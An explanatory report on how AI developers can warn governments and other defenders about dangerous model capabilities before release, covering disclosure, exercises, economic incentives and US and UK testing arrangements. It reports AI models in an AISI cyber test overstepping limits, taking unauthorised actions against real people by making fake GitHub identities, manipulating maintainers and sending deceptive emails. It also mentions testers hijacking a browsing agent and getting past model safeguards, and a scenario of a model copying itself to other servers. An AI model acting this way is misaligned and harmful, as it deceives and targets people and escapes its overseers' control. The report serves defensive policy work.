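# Voluntary Collaboration Between AI Developers, Governments and Other Defenders Before a Model Is Released

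## Who the defenders are and what early collaboration involves

In voluntary collaboration, AI developers choose to tell governments, companies and other outside organizations what they know about a new model's dangerous capabilities before the public can use the model. This collaboration takes forms such as regular meetings, early access to the model and simulated crises.

Early collaboration is meant to give defenders lead time, which is the time between when they learn of a capability and when attackers can use it. A developer tests a model during and after training, so its staff are the first to see what the model can do. If they find that it can break into widely used software but say nothing until launch, the people who maintain that software, and the hospitals and utilities that run it, will find out on the same day as the attackers. In an ordinary product launch, lead time is therefore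 close to zero. The developer controls only part of it, because a thief may copy the model or a rival may build one just as capable.

Finding software flaws is the usual example of a dual-use capability, one that could cause serious harm and may also help defence, because attackers and maintainers look for the same bugs. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic report how suddenly such a capability can arrive. They had asked one of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to run an attacker's code. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained the newer model for this; the skill came with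 general improvements in coding and reasoning. A month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so outsiders who relied on published information would have been planning for a model much weaker at writing exploits.

### Who can act on a warning

A defender is anyone who can reduce the harm from a dangerous capability: a government agency, an infrastructure operator, a software maintainer, a public health body or another AI company. Who counts as a defender depends on the danger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common dangers in those policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A few developers, including xAI and Naver, also name loss of control.

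For a cyber capability, the maintainers of the vulnerable software have the most direct remedy, because they can write a patch. A bank or a water utility usually cannot repair the software, but it can take exposed machines off the internet and watch its networks more closely until it installs the patch. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies and alert everyone else. Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where member firms exchange threat information. A developer with one good contact there can reach small firms it does not know. In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) protects companies that share certain cyber threat information.

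Biological risks involve different defenders. If a public health body learned that a model could help a novice produce a known pathogen, it could check its stocks of tests and treatments and watch more closely for unusual cases. Companies that make DNA to order could tighten their screening, which generally compares orders with known dangerous sequences and so could miss a new design from an AI tool. A software vendor can sometimes ship a patch within days, but a new vaccine takes months at the very least, so thirty days of lead time would help a browser maker much more than a health ministry.

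Loss of control means that a model acts outside the control of the people who run it, for instance by copying itself to other servers. The developer is the first defender, since it can restrict the model or switch it off. Other AI companies can run the same tests on their own models, and cloud providers can refuse to host a runaway model or cut off its computing power. No government agency is as clearly responsible for handling this danger as a health department is for handling an epidemic.

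It is harder for a developer to decide whom to warn about a capability than about a flaw. The developer can report a flaw in one browser to the browser's maker, but the ability to find flaws in browsers, phones and pumps concerns thousands of organisations. A coordinator, or clearinghouse, receives reports of capabilities or flaws and passes them to the right defenders. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

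### Four kinds of collaboration

"Working with government" can describe at least four different activities, and a developer can do any one of them without the others.

The easiest form of early collaboration is a regular meeting between a named person at the developer and a named person at, say, CISA or a browser maker, who also have each other's telephone numbers. Because they only talk, the defender learns just what the developer chooses to share. Anthropic's announcement of *Project Glasswing* (2026), for instance, mentions ongoing discussions with US officials about Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive capabilities.

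Pre-deployment access lets an outside body use a model before its general release. For testing, that body is typically a government institute or a specialist evaluator, which runs its own experiments on the model. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let the US government review its models before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Testing lets officials take their own measurements instead of relying on the developer's word, but it does not itself fix any vulnerabilities. If a tester finds that a model can break into hospital systems, the hospitals are still as exposed as before.

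Early access for defensive use gives the model to people who have systems to protect. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could search their own and open-source code for flaws. Organisations that aren't chosen get no head start, but each extra recipient is another place from which the model could leak. The executive order of June 2026 defines a covered frontier model as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified benchmark, and a trusted partner as an organisation that the developer and government select to receive it early.

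In a joint crisis simulation, developers and defenders practice responding to an invented emergency together. CISA has held two on AI security incidents, described in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Companies also rehearse alone. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have privately worked through the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or power. They are planning for the public and political backlash, mainly by working out how to educate members of Congress. OpenAI told Curi that it conducts preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios; Anthropic declined to comment. Such rehearsals may well help the company, but they don't teach a utility that didn't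 take part whom to call.

Success in one of these activities is poor evidence of success in another. For example, a government institute can be excellent at measuring models and still have no contact with the people who run the water supply.

### Disclosure, response plans and exercises

Most of the working methods come from cybersecurity and emergency management, where they are older than today's AI companies.

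Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling the people who can fix a software flaw about it before telling the public. For example, Anthropic reported a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD to its maintainers and described it in detail only after they had patched it. The finder usually sets a deadline so that maintainers cannot put off acting on a report indefinitely. Carlini and colleagues allow 90 days plus a further 45.

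The procedure takes a lot of work, and both the checking and the repairs take days. At Anthropic, professional reviewers check the most severe bugs by hand before a report goes out, which spares maintainers many doubtful claims. In 198 such checks, the reviewers agreed exactly with the model's own severity rating 89% of the time. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so a developer can evidently give an early warning and still hand maintainers more work than they can finish in time. For some of the rest, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that can later prove it held a document in April 2026 without revealing the contents. Until the patches came, outsiders had to take the total largely on trust.

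An incident response plan sets out in writing who does what, and whom they tell, when a given incident or capability appears. For example, a developer's plan might require that if a model writes working browser exploits in a test, the head of security calls the browser makers and CISA the same day and the developer delays the launch until they reply.

Exercises can test whether such a plan would work. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their decisions in an unfolding scenario without operating real systems. CISA (2023) describes it in a handbook for planners as "a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario". In the glossary entry for its *tabletop materials*, NIST (the US standards institute) describes people with roles in a plan meeting in a classroom, where a facilitator asks them questions. For example, a facilitator might tell a developer, CISA and two power companies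 that thieves are using a stolen model to scan grid software, then ask each of them whom they would call first.

In a functional exercise, participants carry out their real tasks in response to a simulated event. NIST's *Functional Exercise* defines it as an exercise in which staff with operational responsibilities test their plans and readiness in a simulated operational environment. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Exercise Descriptions* adds that events run in real time, although planners usually simulate the movement of people and equipment. For example, a developer's night shift might send an alert about an invented capability through the actual reporting channel, and CISA's duty officers would have to get it to the right utilities within a set time. A tabletop discussion can reveal that two people each expected the other to make a call, but participants have to place the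 call to discover that the number no longer works.

An after-action report describes what an exercise or a real response showed and what the participants should correct. FEMA pairs it with an improvement plan and expects it to record strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions. In a typical entry, the participants might write that the alert took five hours because the contact list named an official who had left, and that the developer will now check the list every quarter.

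### From the 2023 commitments to regular contact

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised internal and external security testing of their systems before release, and promised to share information with governments, researchers and one another about managing AI risks. Eight more companies signed up that September.

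In November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute that could do some of this testing. Developers at the summit agreed to work with the British institute on testing models before deployment. Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models (the most capable of their time) for the British government. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

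Companies began publishing their own safety policies in September 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had done so, by METR's count. METR found nine elements that recur across the policies, such as capability thresholds, protection of the model against theft, and conditions for halting deployment. These elements mostly concern what a developer does to its own model, and they do not include warning outside defenders. A June 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities went further, recommending that developers meet defenders regularly and run crisis simulations with them.

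### What "voluntary" means

An arrangement is voluntary when a developer has no legal duty to take part and faces no legal penalty for declining. Developers may still have related legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with their capability thresholds, but it gives defenders no right to early access. The executive order of June 2026 is voluntary by its terms. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads it as encouraging early access without requiring it, and a legal commentary in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required a licence without a statute.

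Critics on both the left and right think the label "voluntary" is misleading. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both argue that developers now need permission in practice, and both point to events in June. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news".

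The export controls can hardly have been punishment for Anthropic refusing to join the voluntary framework, because officials did not finish it until August, when CBS News published *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The Center for American Progress also allows that the action may have been legitimate. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence for the critics, since the company gave up an open launch it plainly wanted merely because it was asked to, just after the government had pulled a competitor's models. Outsiders cannot easily establish what a developer would risk by refusing. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration had still not published the framework.

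## Why a developer would warn defenders: models and proposals

The argument for warning defenders early is mostly subtraction. Suppose that defenders need P days to fix a weakness once they know about it, and that they have L days of lead time. Then the number of days on which attackers can exploit the weakness is

exposure = max(0, P − L)

where the "max" only stops the answer from going below zero. Let P be 60. If defenders learn of the weakness at launch, L is 0 and attackers have 60 days. If L is 30, the length of the window in US policy, they have 30. If L is 90, defenders finish a month before the launch and attackers have none. The last 30 of those 90 days achieve nothing, at least for this weakness, so anyone arguing about how long a launch should wait needs some idea of P first.

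The formula leaves out a good deal. Leaks shorten L. If a developer plans for 90 days but a thief copies the model on day 20, L is really 20, and attackers have 40 days. Slow patching lengthens P, and does so unevenly. If 70% of hospitals install a patch by day 60 and the rest take until day 150, 90 days of lead time still leaves the slow hospitals exposed for 60 days, and they are probably the ones with the fewest technicians. The formula also ignores the downsides of waiting and treats every day as equally dangerous, although a day on which one spy agency has the capability is presumably less dangerous to most hospitals than a day on which anyone with a subscription has it.

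The developer bears most of that cost, in lost sales, while other people get most of the benefit. Two economic models from the 2000s help explain when a company would warn others anyway.

### When firms share and when they free-ride

Economists took up the question when the US government was encouraging companies to join ISACs. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security, trying to minimize the sum of that spending and the expected loss from a breach. If one firm shares what it learns, part of its spending also protects the other, at no direct cost to the firm that shares.

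In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of protection from a partner is as good as a dollar the firm spends itself. Suppose two firms would each spend $100,000 without sharing, and each now passes on half of what it learns. Each then ends up spending about $66,700, because that sum plus half of the partner's $66,700 comes to about $100,000. Both firms are as secure as before and spend a third less.

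Gordon and colleagues prove that sharing security information always lowers a firm's total expected cost in their model, but it does not always make the firm safer, because the firm spends less on its own security. In one of their numerical examples, the firm stands to lose 100 units in a breach. When its partner shares information, the firm cuts its own spending from 1.70 units to 1.56, and the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off overall, but its customers, who are not in the model, might be worse off.

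The arrangement is also unstable. Suppose firm A stops sharing and firm B, knowing this, keeps sharing. B now gets nothing from A and goes back to spending $100,000. A receives half the benefit of that spending, so it needs to spend only $50,000. A has saved $16,700 and cost B $33,300. Economists call A's behaviour free-riding. B has the same incentive to stop sharing. When the firms are free to choose how much to share, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither firm would want to change on its own) is for both to share nothing.

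Gordon and colleagues propose a solution in which the sharing body would charge each member for the losses that other members suffer, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to what those losses would be if everyone behaved ideally. Each firm would then care about other members' breaches as much as its own. But the body would need to measure the losses and know how spending affects everyone's chance of a breach, which would be hard for an ISAC.

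Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a much more optimistic result by including customers in their model. Two firms selling competing products first decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. Customers feel safer buying from a firm whose rival shares security information with it, so sharing by one firm raises demand for the other's product. But a firm that shares also risks news of its own breaches getting out and driving customers away.

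With these assumptions, firms share some information but never all of it, and sharing encourages security spending instead of replacing it. If one firm shares or invests more, so does the other. Tougher competition increases sharing, because sharing raises demand for the rival's product. The rival can then raise its price, which makes it easier for the first firm to raise its own. Firms whose products are close substitutes have the most to gain from avoiding a price war. Large firms also share more than small ones, since they spread the benefit over more sales. These results all require that sharing reassures customers. If sharing by one firm put customers off the other's product, neither firm would share anything.

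### How well the models fit AI developers

In both models, firms exchange the same sort of information, whereas a developer that warns a water utility gets little back. In the 2003 model, a firm has a motive to stay silent because a partner that receives its information spends less on security and then has less to pass on. That motive doesn't apply to the developer, which never relied on the utility for protection. But the developer also lacks the reward for sharing, since a hack of the utility may cause it no more than some damage to its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

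So the developer may be close to indifferent, and small things could decide whether it warns defenders. It has already paid for the tests, which its own safety policy usually requires, and a telephone call takes little effort, but a lawyer's worries may be enough to prevent the call. This is more hopeful than if every firm had a strong reason to stay silent, because modest changes, such as a safe place to send the report, could make a difference. However, this applies only to warnings, since delaying a launch can be very expensive and neither model includes that cost.

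Gal-Or and Ghose's assumption about customers looks reasonable for software flaws. Project Glasswing's partners are also potential buyers of AI services, so a developer that helps them patch their systems has probably not hurt its chances of selling to them. With biology, a warning could easily put customers off, since few would be reassured to hear that a model can help a novice produce a pathogen. If so, developers would have the least commercial reason to warn about the dangers for which P is longest. This is a guess about customers, but it is a reason not to assume that developers who warn defenders about browser bugs will also warn them about pathogens.

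Rival AI developers have a less clear incentive to warn each other. Gordon and colleagues assumed that a firm's profits do not depend on whether its rival suffers a breach, and pointed out that a firm that gained from a rival's breach would have one more reason to keep quiet. An AI company might well gain customers after a competitor's disaster. But the government might also become stricter with every developer, as perhaps happened to OpenAI with GPT-5.6 after officials had restricted Anthropic's models. Test results are also commercially sensitive, because a competitor can learn from them what is now possible.

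*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds a motive for vagueness that neither model includes. A company that writes down exactly when it would act gives up flexibility it may want later in dealing with regulators and competitors, so vagueness is useful to it even when sharing information would do it no harm.

### The coordinated disclosure proposal

The June 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities is an attempt to design the missing channel. It draws on interviews with 66 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, and is roughly modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It identifies four gaps.

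The evaluation gap is that nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably, and people don't agree on which ones count. Some interviewees complained that a test built for one company's model often could not run on another's. The drafters mostly leave this problem to others. The reporting gap is that companies fear an agency will leak their secrets, and people outside the companies often do not know where to send a report. A tester who got nuclear secrets out of a model might also commit a crime by receiving them.

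The coordination gap is that no US body has both the responsibility and the funding to collect reports and pass them on. In 2024 an executive order from President Biden required developers to report some test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. But the bureau was poorly placed to share them with other agencies, and the order relied on a legal power that officials had previously used for surveys of the defence industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The last gap, the defence gap, is that no agency is clearly responsible for some of the risks, especially those from models that act autonomously or deceive people.

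Under the proposal, whoever discovers a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The finder would usually be the developer, but could be an outside evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. The coordinator would assess the type of danger and its urgency, then send the report to a working group of defenders led by an agency that knows the field. The suggested leads are CISA for cyberattacks, the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons. The proposal has no obvious lead agency for autonomous models, so the coordinator would keep those reports. The most serious cases would go to the President and the National Security Council.

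With a single point of contact, a researcher who finds something alarming does not have to work out which of a dozen agencies to call. A whole working group can also receive the report at once, so its members know whom they should be working with. The drafters wanted to keep other routes open, so a company that already knows the right person at the health department could still call that person directly. The Treasury's clearinghouse is narrower because it deals with software flaws, not with what models can do.

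A report would identify the developer and the model, mark how sensitive the information is, and list all the dangerous-capability tests with their results. It would also cover the safeguards in place, the current incident response plan, and the computing power behind the model, including the location of the data centre. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data, and techniques for training and fine-tuning, because these would be valuable to competitors and thieves. Leaving them out makes sense, but if a tester brought out a capability by fine-tuning the model, the agency might be unable to repeat the result from the report alone and would have to ask for access.

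The drafters estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 a report. Staff would account for $6 million, at $400,000 each including overheads, and most of the rest would go on secure systems. Five companies that each tested for five capabilities every quarter, and reported every time, would send 100 reports a year. At 1,000 reports, each staff member would handle more than one a week. The budget is tiny by the AI industry's standards, but it covers only sorting and forwarding reports. One report of a capability like Mythos Preview's can lead to the discovery of a great many separate software flaws, which others would have to fix.

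#### The two invented cases

In the proposal's worked example, a developer finds partway through training that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA repeats the evaluation, is alarmed, and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws across several industries so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but the attack has little effect.

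Everything goes right in this example. Nobody steals the model, the operators install their patches, and the hostile state takes a year to catch up, so L is about 365. If it had taken two months, many of the same operators would still have been patching. The example is useful for showing who would contact whom, but it is not evidence that they would do so in time.

In a second, less reassuring example, academic testers discover that a new biological design tool can produce plausible viruses that look unlike any known pathogen, so the usual screening of DNA orders would miss them. Others could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. In that time, government laboratories must confirm the finding, DNA companies must find a way to screen by function instead of resemblance, and researchers begin looking at vaccines and antibodies. Here P could easily exceed L, and the drafters expect defenders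 to keep watching the technology and build up countermeasures gradually.

The proposal is often useful as a guide to voluntary action, but its drafters would have preferred that Congress require reports. As a fallback, they suggest contracts in which a developer would promise accurate reports, and agencies would promise to keep them confidential and use them only for agreed purposes. The contracts would reduce the drawbacks of sharing but add no reward for it, so they would work best if developers really are close to indifferent about sharing.

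### What a standing relationship would look like

The sixth of the proposal's seven recommendations is that developers write response plans for dangerous capabilities and hold regular meetings and crisis simulations to build relationships with the defenders those plans depend on. Developers could do this without any new law. The proposal covers this recommendation in only a few paragraphs, but the details aren't hard to imagine.

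For a developer whose next model may be able to attack the control software in power stations and waterworks, the plan would specify the test result that triggers it, such as working exploits against two of five practice systems, and who decides whether a result counts. It would also specify what the company does with its own model on the first day: who loses access, whether training stops, and whether the launch date moves.

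Next, the developer would list the defenders for that capability. The list might include the companies that make the control software, CISA, the Department of Energy, the ISACs for electricity and water, and other AI developers whose models may soon have the same capability. The list for a model that helps to design pathogens would be almost entirely different, so one general plan is not enough.

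Each entry on the map needs a named person, a deputy, and a phone number that someone answers at night. The two sides should also agree in advance on how to send a confidential file and who else may read it. Lawyers can take weeks to draft a confidentiality agreement, so starting after the discovery would shorten the lead time.

At a monthly meeting, the developer could say which tests it is about to run and what it expects to find, and the defender could say which results would change what it does. A water utility, for example, would care very much whether a model can get from the office network to the pumps, but may not care whether it scores 40% or 60% on a benchmark. The developer might then design a better test. It might also give a rough forecast months before the capability exists, which is the easiest way to give the defender more time to prepare. Twice a year, the same people could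 rehearse the plan in a simulation.

In the formula, all this mostly shortens P. Suppose P is 60 days, of which defenders spend 10 reaching the right people and deciding whether to believe the warning, 20 writing the patch and 30 installing it. If good contacts cut the first 10 days to one, P falls to 51 days. With 30 days of lead time, exposure falls from 30 days to 21. That is well worth having, but writing and installing the patch still take 50 days.

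Relationships also take time to maintain. A developer that met each of twelve defenders every month would hold 144 meetings a year, and each defender would have several developers to meet. Large companies could manage this, but a small team that has published a biological design tool would need a coordinator or an industry body to do much of it for them.

### Later proposals

The 2024 proposal is about sharing what a particular model can do. Mengesha wants organisations to share their intentions as well, so that in a crisis they do not have to guess what the others are about to do. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to invest together to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know where the danger point lay, they stopped investing enough, although all of them would have preferred to cooperate.

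Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan setting out what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside for it. The registry would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts, so that these could be found before a crisis. For example, a cloud provider might plan to wipe a runaway model's servers within the hour, while the developer's plan relied on studying those servers for a day.

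To make the plans credible, Mengesha suggests rewards such as easier access to public contracts, and bonds that an organisation would forfeit if it failed to act as promised. The bonds are hard to reconcile with voluntary participation, because a company that doubted its own plan could decline to take part. Mengesha also warns that organisations may file impressive plans they cannot carry out, or treat the filing itself as preparation. The minimum version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular tabletop exercises.

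Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect little binding international agreement on AI until a disaster forces it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a policy institute in London, they recommend setting up channels of communication for cross-border crises in advance. These include networks in which technical experts from different countries already know one another, and diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. They also recommend that AI companies have emergency lines to their governments. Where competition stops a company from sharing details, it could at least contribute anonymous or combined figures.

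Wilkinson and colleagues' main encouraging case is the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, when technical specialists could work together without waiting for diplomats. The case supports the idea that existing contacts help once the damage has started, but it is weaker evidence on whether a company would use them to report a capability that has not hurt anyone. They also want companies to agree on joint crisis procedures that override competition, but admit that present conditions are very unfavourable to this.

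*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) fits AI into the four phases of China's existing emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In the first phase, AI companies would tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and improvements in capability, and set up dedicated channels to the authorities. Tabletop exercises appear only in the last phase, to preserve the lessons of past incidents and near misses. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, would have developers rehearse with defenders for a capability that has not yet caused any problems.

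Because they do not want to rely on goodwill, Zhang and colleagues would have regulators require a safety policy and tests for catastrophic risks before a developer could register a model for public use. None of the three Chinese companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety policy had done so. Anthropic, an American company, also backed away from a commitment in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Some companies do promise in their policies to warn others. In its 2025 policy, for instance, Google DeepMind says it will share information with the appropriate authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level, but that helps a hospital only if the authorities pass the warning on.

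### Leaks, overload and tipping off attackers

Companies have some reason to fear that a warning will leak. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how the security firm Next Generation Software Services broke with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting flaws, in January 2003. The firm accused CERT of passing its findings to outsiders, including possible competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list.

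The 2024 proposal addresses this by limiting what the report contains and who can read it, with legal protection for trade secrets. More readers make a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients and about 40% with 50. A developer can reduce the damage from a leak by telling most recipients only what to do, such as taking certain machines offline by Friday, and sharing the test results only with the few who need them.

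Agencies may also receive more warnings than they can read. The 2024 proposal warns that companies might report everything if they feared punishment for leaving something out, and cites the troubles of the CyberTipline, the American hotline for child sexual abuse material. It would have the coordinator use a standard form, give priority to finders with a good record, and sort reports by the action they call for. CISA already sorts software flaws this way, using labels such as "track" and "act". People must still agree on what the labels mean. The proposal notes that one reader might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

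A voluntary system should suffer less from defensive over-reporting, since nobody is penalized for not reporting. But sorting reports helps agencies more than it helps the people who fix the flaws. The maintainers who were still working through Mythos Preview's findings mostly needed more people to help them rather than better labels on the findings.

The hardest objection to answer is that a warning may alert attackers. Learning that a model can hack into power stations could encourage a foreign intelligence service to steal it or build its own. The drafters propose limiting who is told until defences are ready. Defenders keep their lead time as long as attackers either do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it, so a leak need not end that lead if the developer has guarded the model well.

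Whether silence would be safer depends on how the capability came about. Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits was a by-product of general progress, which every large developer is pursuing. Rivals were likely to develop the same skill anyway, so silence would mainly have left the maintainers unprepared. If a capability depended on an unusual trick that only one laboratory knew, there would be a better case for at first telling only two or three defenders who could act on it.

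## Government access to unreleased models: the documented record

Governments have had more regular access to unreleased models than any other outside defender. American developers have given CAISI access under written agreements since 2024. A White House framework has also been in place since August 2026, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models it covers. For most defenders, the value of this access depends on what officials share and how soon.

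### Testing agreements with CAISI

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its public release and do research with the developer.

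Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards than the public version, or with none. A chatbot with its normal safeguards refuses to write an exploit, so tests mostly measure how well it refuses. With the safeguards off, testers can measure what the model could do for someone who stole it or found a way around its safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where testers can ask about subjects such as nuclear weapons without exposing secrets in their questions.

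Staff from other agencies may join the tests. They regularly send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from across the government. A finding about power stations could therefore reach the Department of Energy fairly easily. The announcement mentions no similar route to the companies that run the stations.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements 20 months earlier. Some were of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST does not break down the total, so it may include tests done after release, and outsiders cannot tell how often a result changed a launch or led to a warning.

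The announcement is also vague about how findings get back to the developer, but OpenAI described one example in September 2025. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user, and later attacked the released version. Its testers found two new flaws that, combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, let them take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within one business day, which was possible because no other defender had to act. If testers found that a model could break into hospital equipment, thousands of organisations that have no agreement with CAISI would have to act.

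Published test results have usually come too late to serve as warnings. In December 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI released o1, the American and British institutes jointly reported that the model had solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity exercises, against 35% for the best model they compared it with. Only OpenAI and the two governments had the benefit of the test before the release.

### Testing in Britain

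AISI also works by agreement. The British government signed legally non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and by that December AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models. Its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. But getting past one model's safeguards on questions about biological weapons took them more than seven hours, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. Testers' reports may have contributed to this improvement, although the developers were working on the problem anyway.

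AISI's cybersecurity evaluations have also shown that testing can be hazardous. In July 2026, it evaluated Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of OpenAI's new model, with internet access and with key cyber safeguards turned off. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models set up fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate real software maintainers and sent deceptive emails.

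AISI attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. Its researchers do not fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets, and it is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring. Maintainers can learn something from the episode about how an AI agent might approach them, though some learned it by being targets of a government test. Officials had already cleared GPT-5.6 for general release when AISI's findings came out.

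### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access to models. NIST was only one of the bodies they had to consult. The order's text in the Federal Register does not mention CAISI, which NIST had described four weeks earlier as industry's main point of contact in the government.

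After consulting CISA and several White House officials, the director of the NSA decides whether a model passes the threshold for a covered frontier model. The threshold is classified, and the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The secrecy is reasonable, because a published threshold would tell foreign governments what worries the NSA and a developer could tune a model to score just below it. But it also means a developer can't work out for itself whether its next model is covered, so the framework's first function is to let it ask.

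The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the order would not apply to a model that could help a novice produce a pathogen but was poor at hacking. CAISI's agreements are broader, since they concern national security risks in general.

If a model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets during that time. The partners' access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners. For the small organisations that take longest to patch, the most relevant provision is a separate one that directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

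The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. This clause stops officials from using that section as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not forbid them from restricting a model under another law. Another clause states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue the government for violating the licensing clause.

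### Whose thirty days they are

The 30 days cover only the government's access. They end when the trusted partners get the model, which is when the partners' own lead time starts.

Suppose a developer gives a model to the government on September 1, to trusted partners on October 1, and to the public, including attackers, on October 15. The government has 44 days of lead time, the partners have 14, and a hospital that nobody has warned has none. If each needs 60 days to fix its systems, the partners are exposed for 46 days and the hospital for all 60.

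The 14 days in this example do not come from the order. A developer could give its partners the model three months before launch, or the afternoon before. The 30 days are a maximum, so giving the government three days would also be consistent with the order's text.

Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Cutting this to 30 made the arrangement much less burdensome for developers. It probably made much less difference to defenders, because 60 more days of officials-only access would help a water utility only if the officials shared information with it.

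Officials who have access to an unreleased model may not be free to warn defenders about what they learn. The order requires confidentiality and nondisclosure rules for the access period. Few companies would hand over an unreleased model without such rules, but the rules could prevent an official from explaining to a utility why it should take a particular machine offline. The order leaves open whether officials may warn defenders before the trusted partners get access. Its provision for sharing the benchmark assessments covers AI developers and researchers but does not mention infrastructure operators.

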